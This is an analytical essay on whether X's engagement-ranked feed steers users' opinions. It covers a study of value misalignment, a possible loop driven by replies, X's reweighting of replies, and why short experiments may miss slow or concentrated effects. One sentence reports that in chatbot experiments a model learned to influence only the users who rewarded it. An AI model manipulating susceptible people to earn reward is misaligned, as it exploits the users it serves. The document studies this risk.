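*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examines the part that replies might play. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, and checked which posts the algorithm was more likely to show.

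The study compared rankings of the values using a correlation that runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

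The posts people liked and reposted mostly fit their values. The posts they replied to fit less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some users reply to posts they object to, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, and they reply to those too.

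The evidence for this loop is still thin. The study had usable labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers also observed each person's feed at only one time, so they didn't see a loop develop. They acknowledge that future work must test whether the mechanism is causal.

Even if a loop of this kind were confirmed, it might not change the people using the feed. Suppose a woman has always argued with posts that annoy her. A feed that learns this will show her more of them, and she will argue more often without becoming more argumentative. If the arguments also made her quicker to take offence, the loop would be causing drift, but not necessarily steering her.

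X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed part of the account. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that the model that predicts replies was the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). In July 2026, X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

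Bier gave no data, but the episode fits the view that the company's choice of target caused the problem. Changing one weight apparently solved most of the problem, at least for a month, whereas a system that was steering users towards anger might have found another way to provoke them.

Epstein and colleagues have also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values a user reports. Epstein acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that such feeds could merely echo people's tastes. The same problem arose when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference.

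### How much a few weeks can exclude

None of these studies measured whether changes in opinion led people to engage more, and none had access to the training process. A null result on opinions can still count against steering, because a recommender can't increase engagement by changing opinions if they don't change. How strongly it counts depends on how long the effects take to build up and whom they reach.

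Suppose an experiment lasts three months and can detect a shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale of opinion. It would miss the effect of a feed that moves people by 0.5 points every three months. If nothing reversed that shift, it would reach 10 points after five years. But if a fifth of the accumulated shift faded every three months, the total would never exceed 2.5 points. The Facebook and Instagram experiments rule out large average shifts within three months, but they can't show whether smaller shifts would keep growing or level off.

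Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If 1 percent of users moved by 20 points and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not rule out a small, highly susceptible group. This matters for steering because a recommender that personalizes its choices could learn to influence only the people who respond. In the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to do this when just 2 percent of users rewarded it.

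Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. Iyer notes that people on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Politicians and publishers also continued to write for the ranked feed that most people used. Some Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook that ranking made them write harsher posts. If it did, both groups in an experiment will see those posts, and comparing the groups will miss much of the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole countries or other largely separate communities, and track what people there write as well as what they read.
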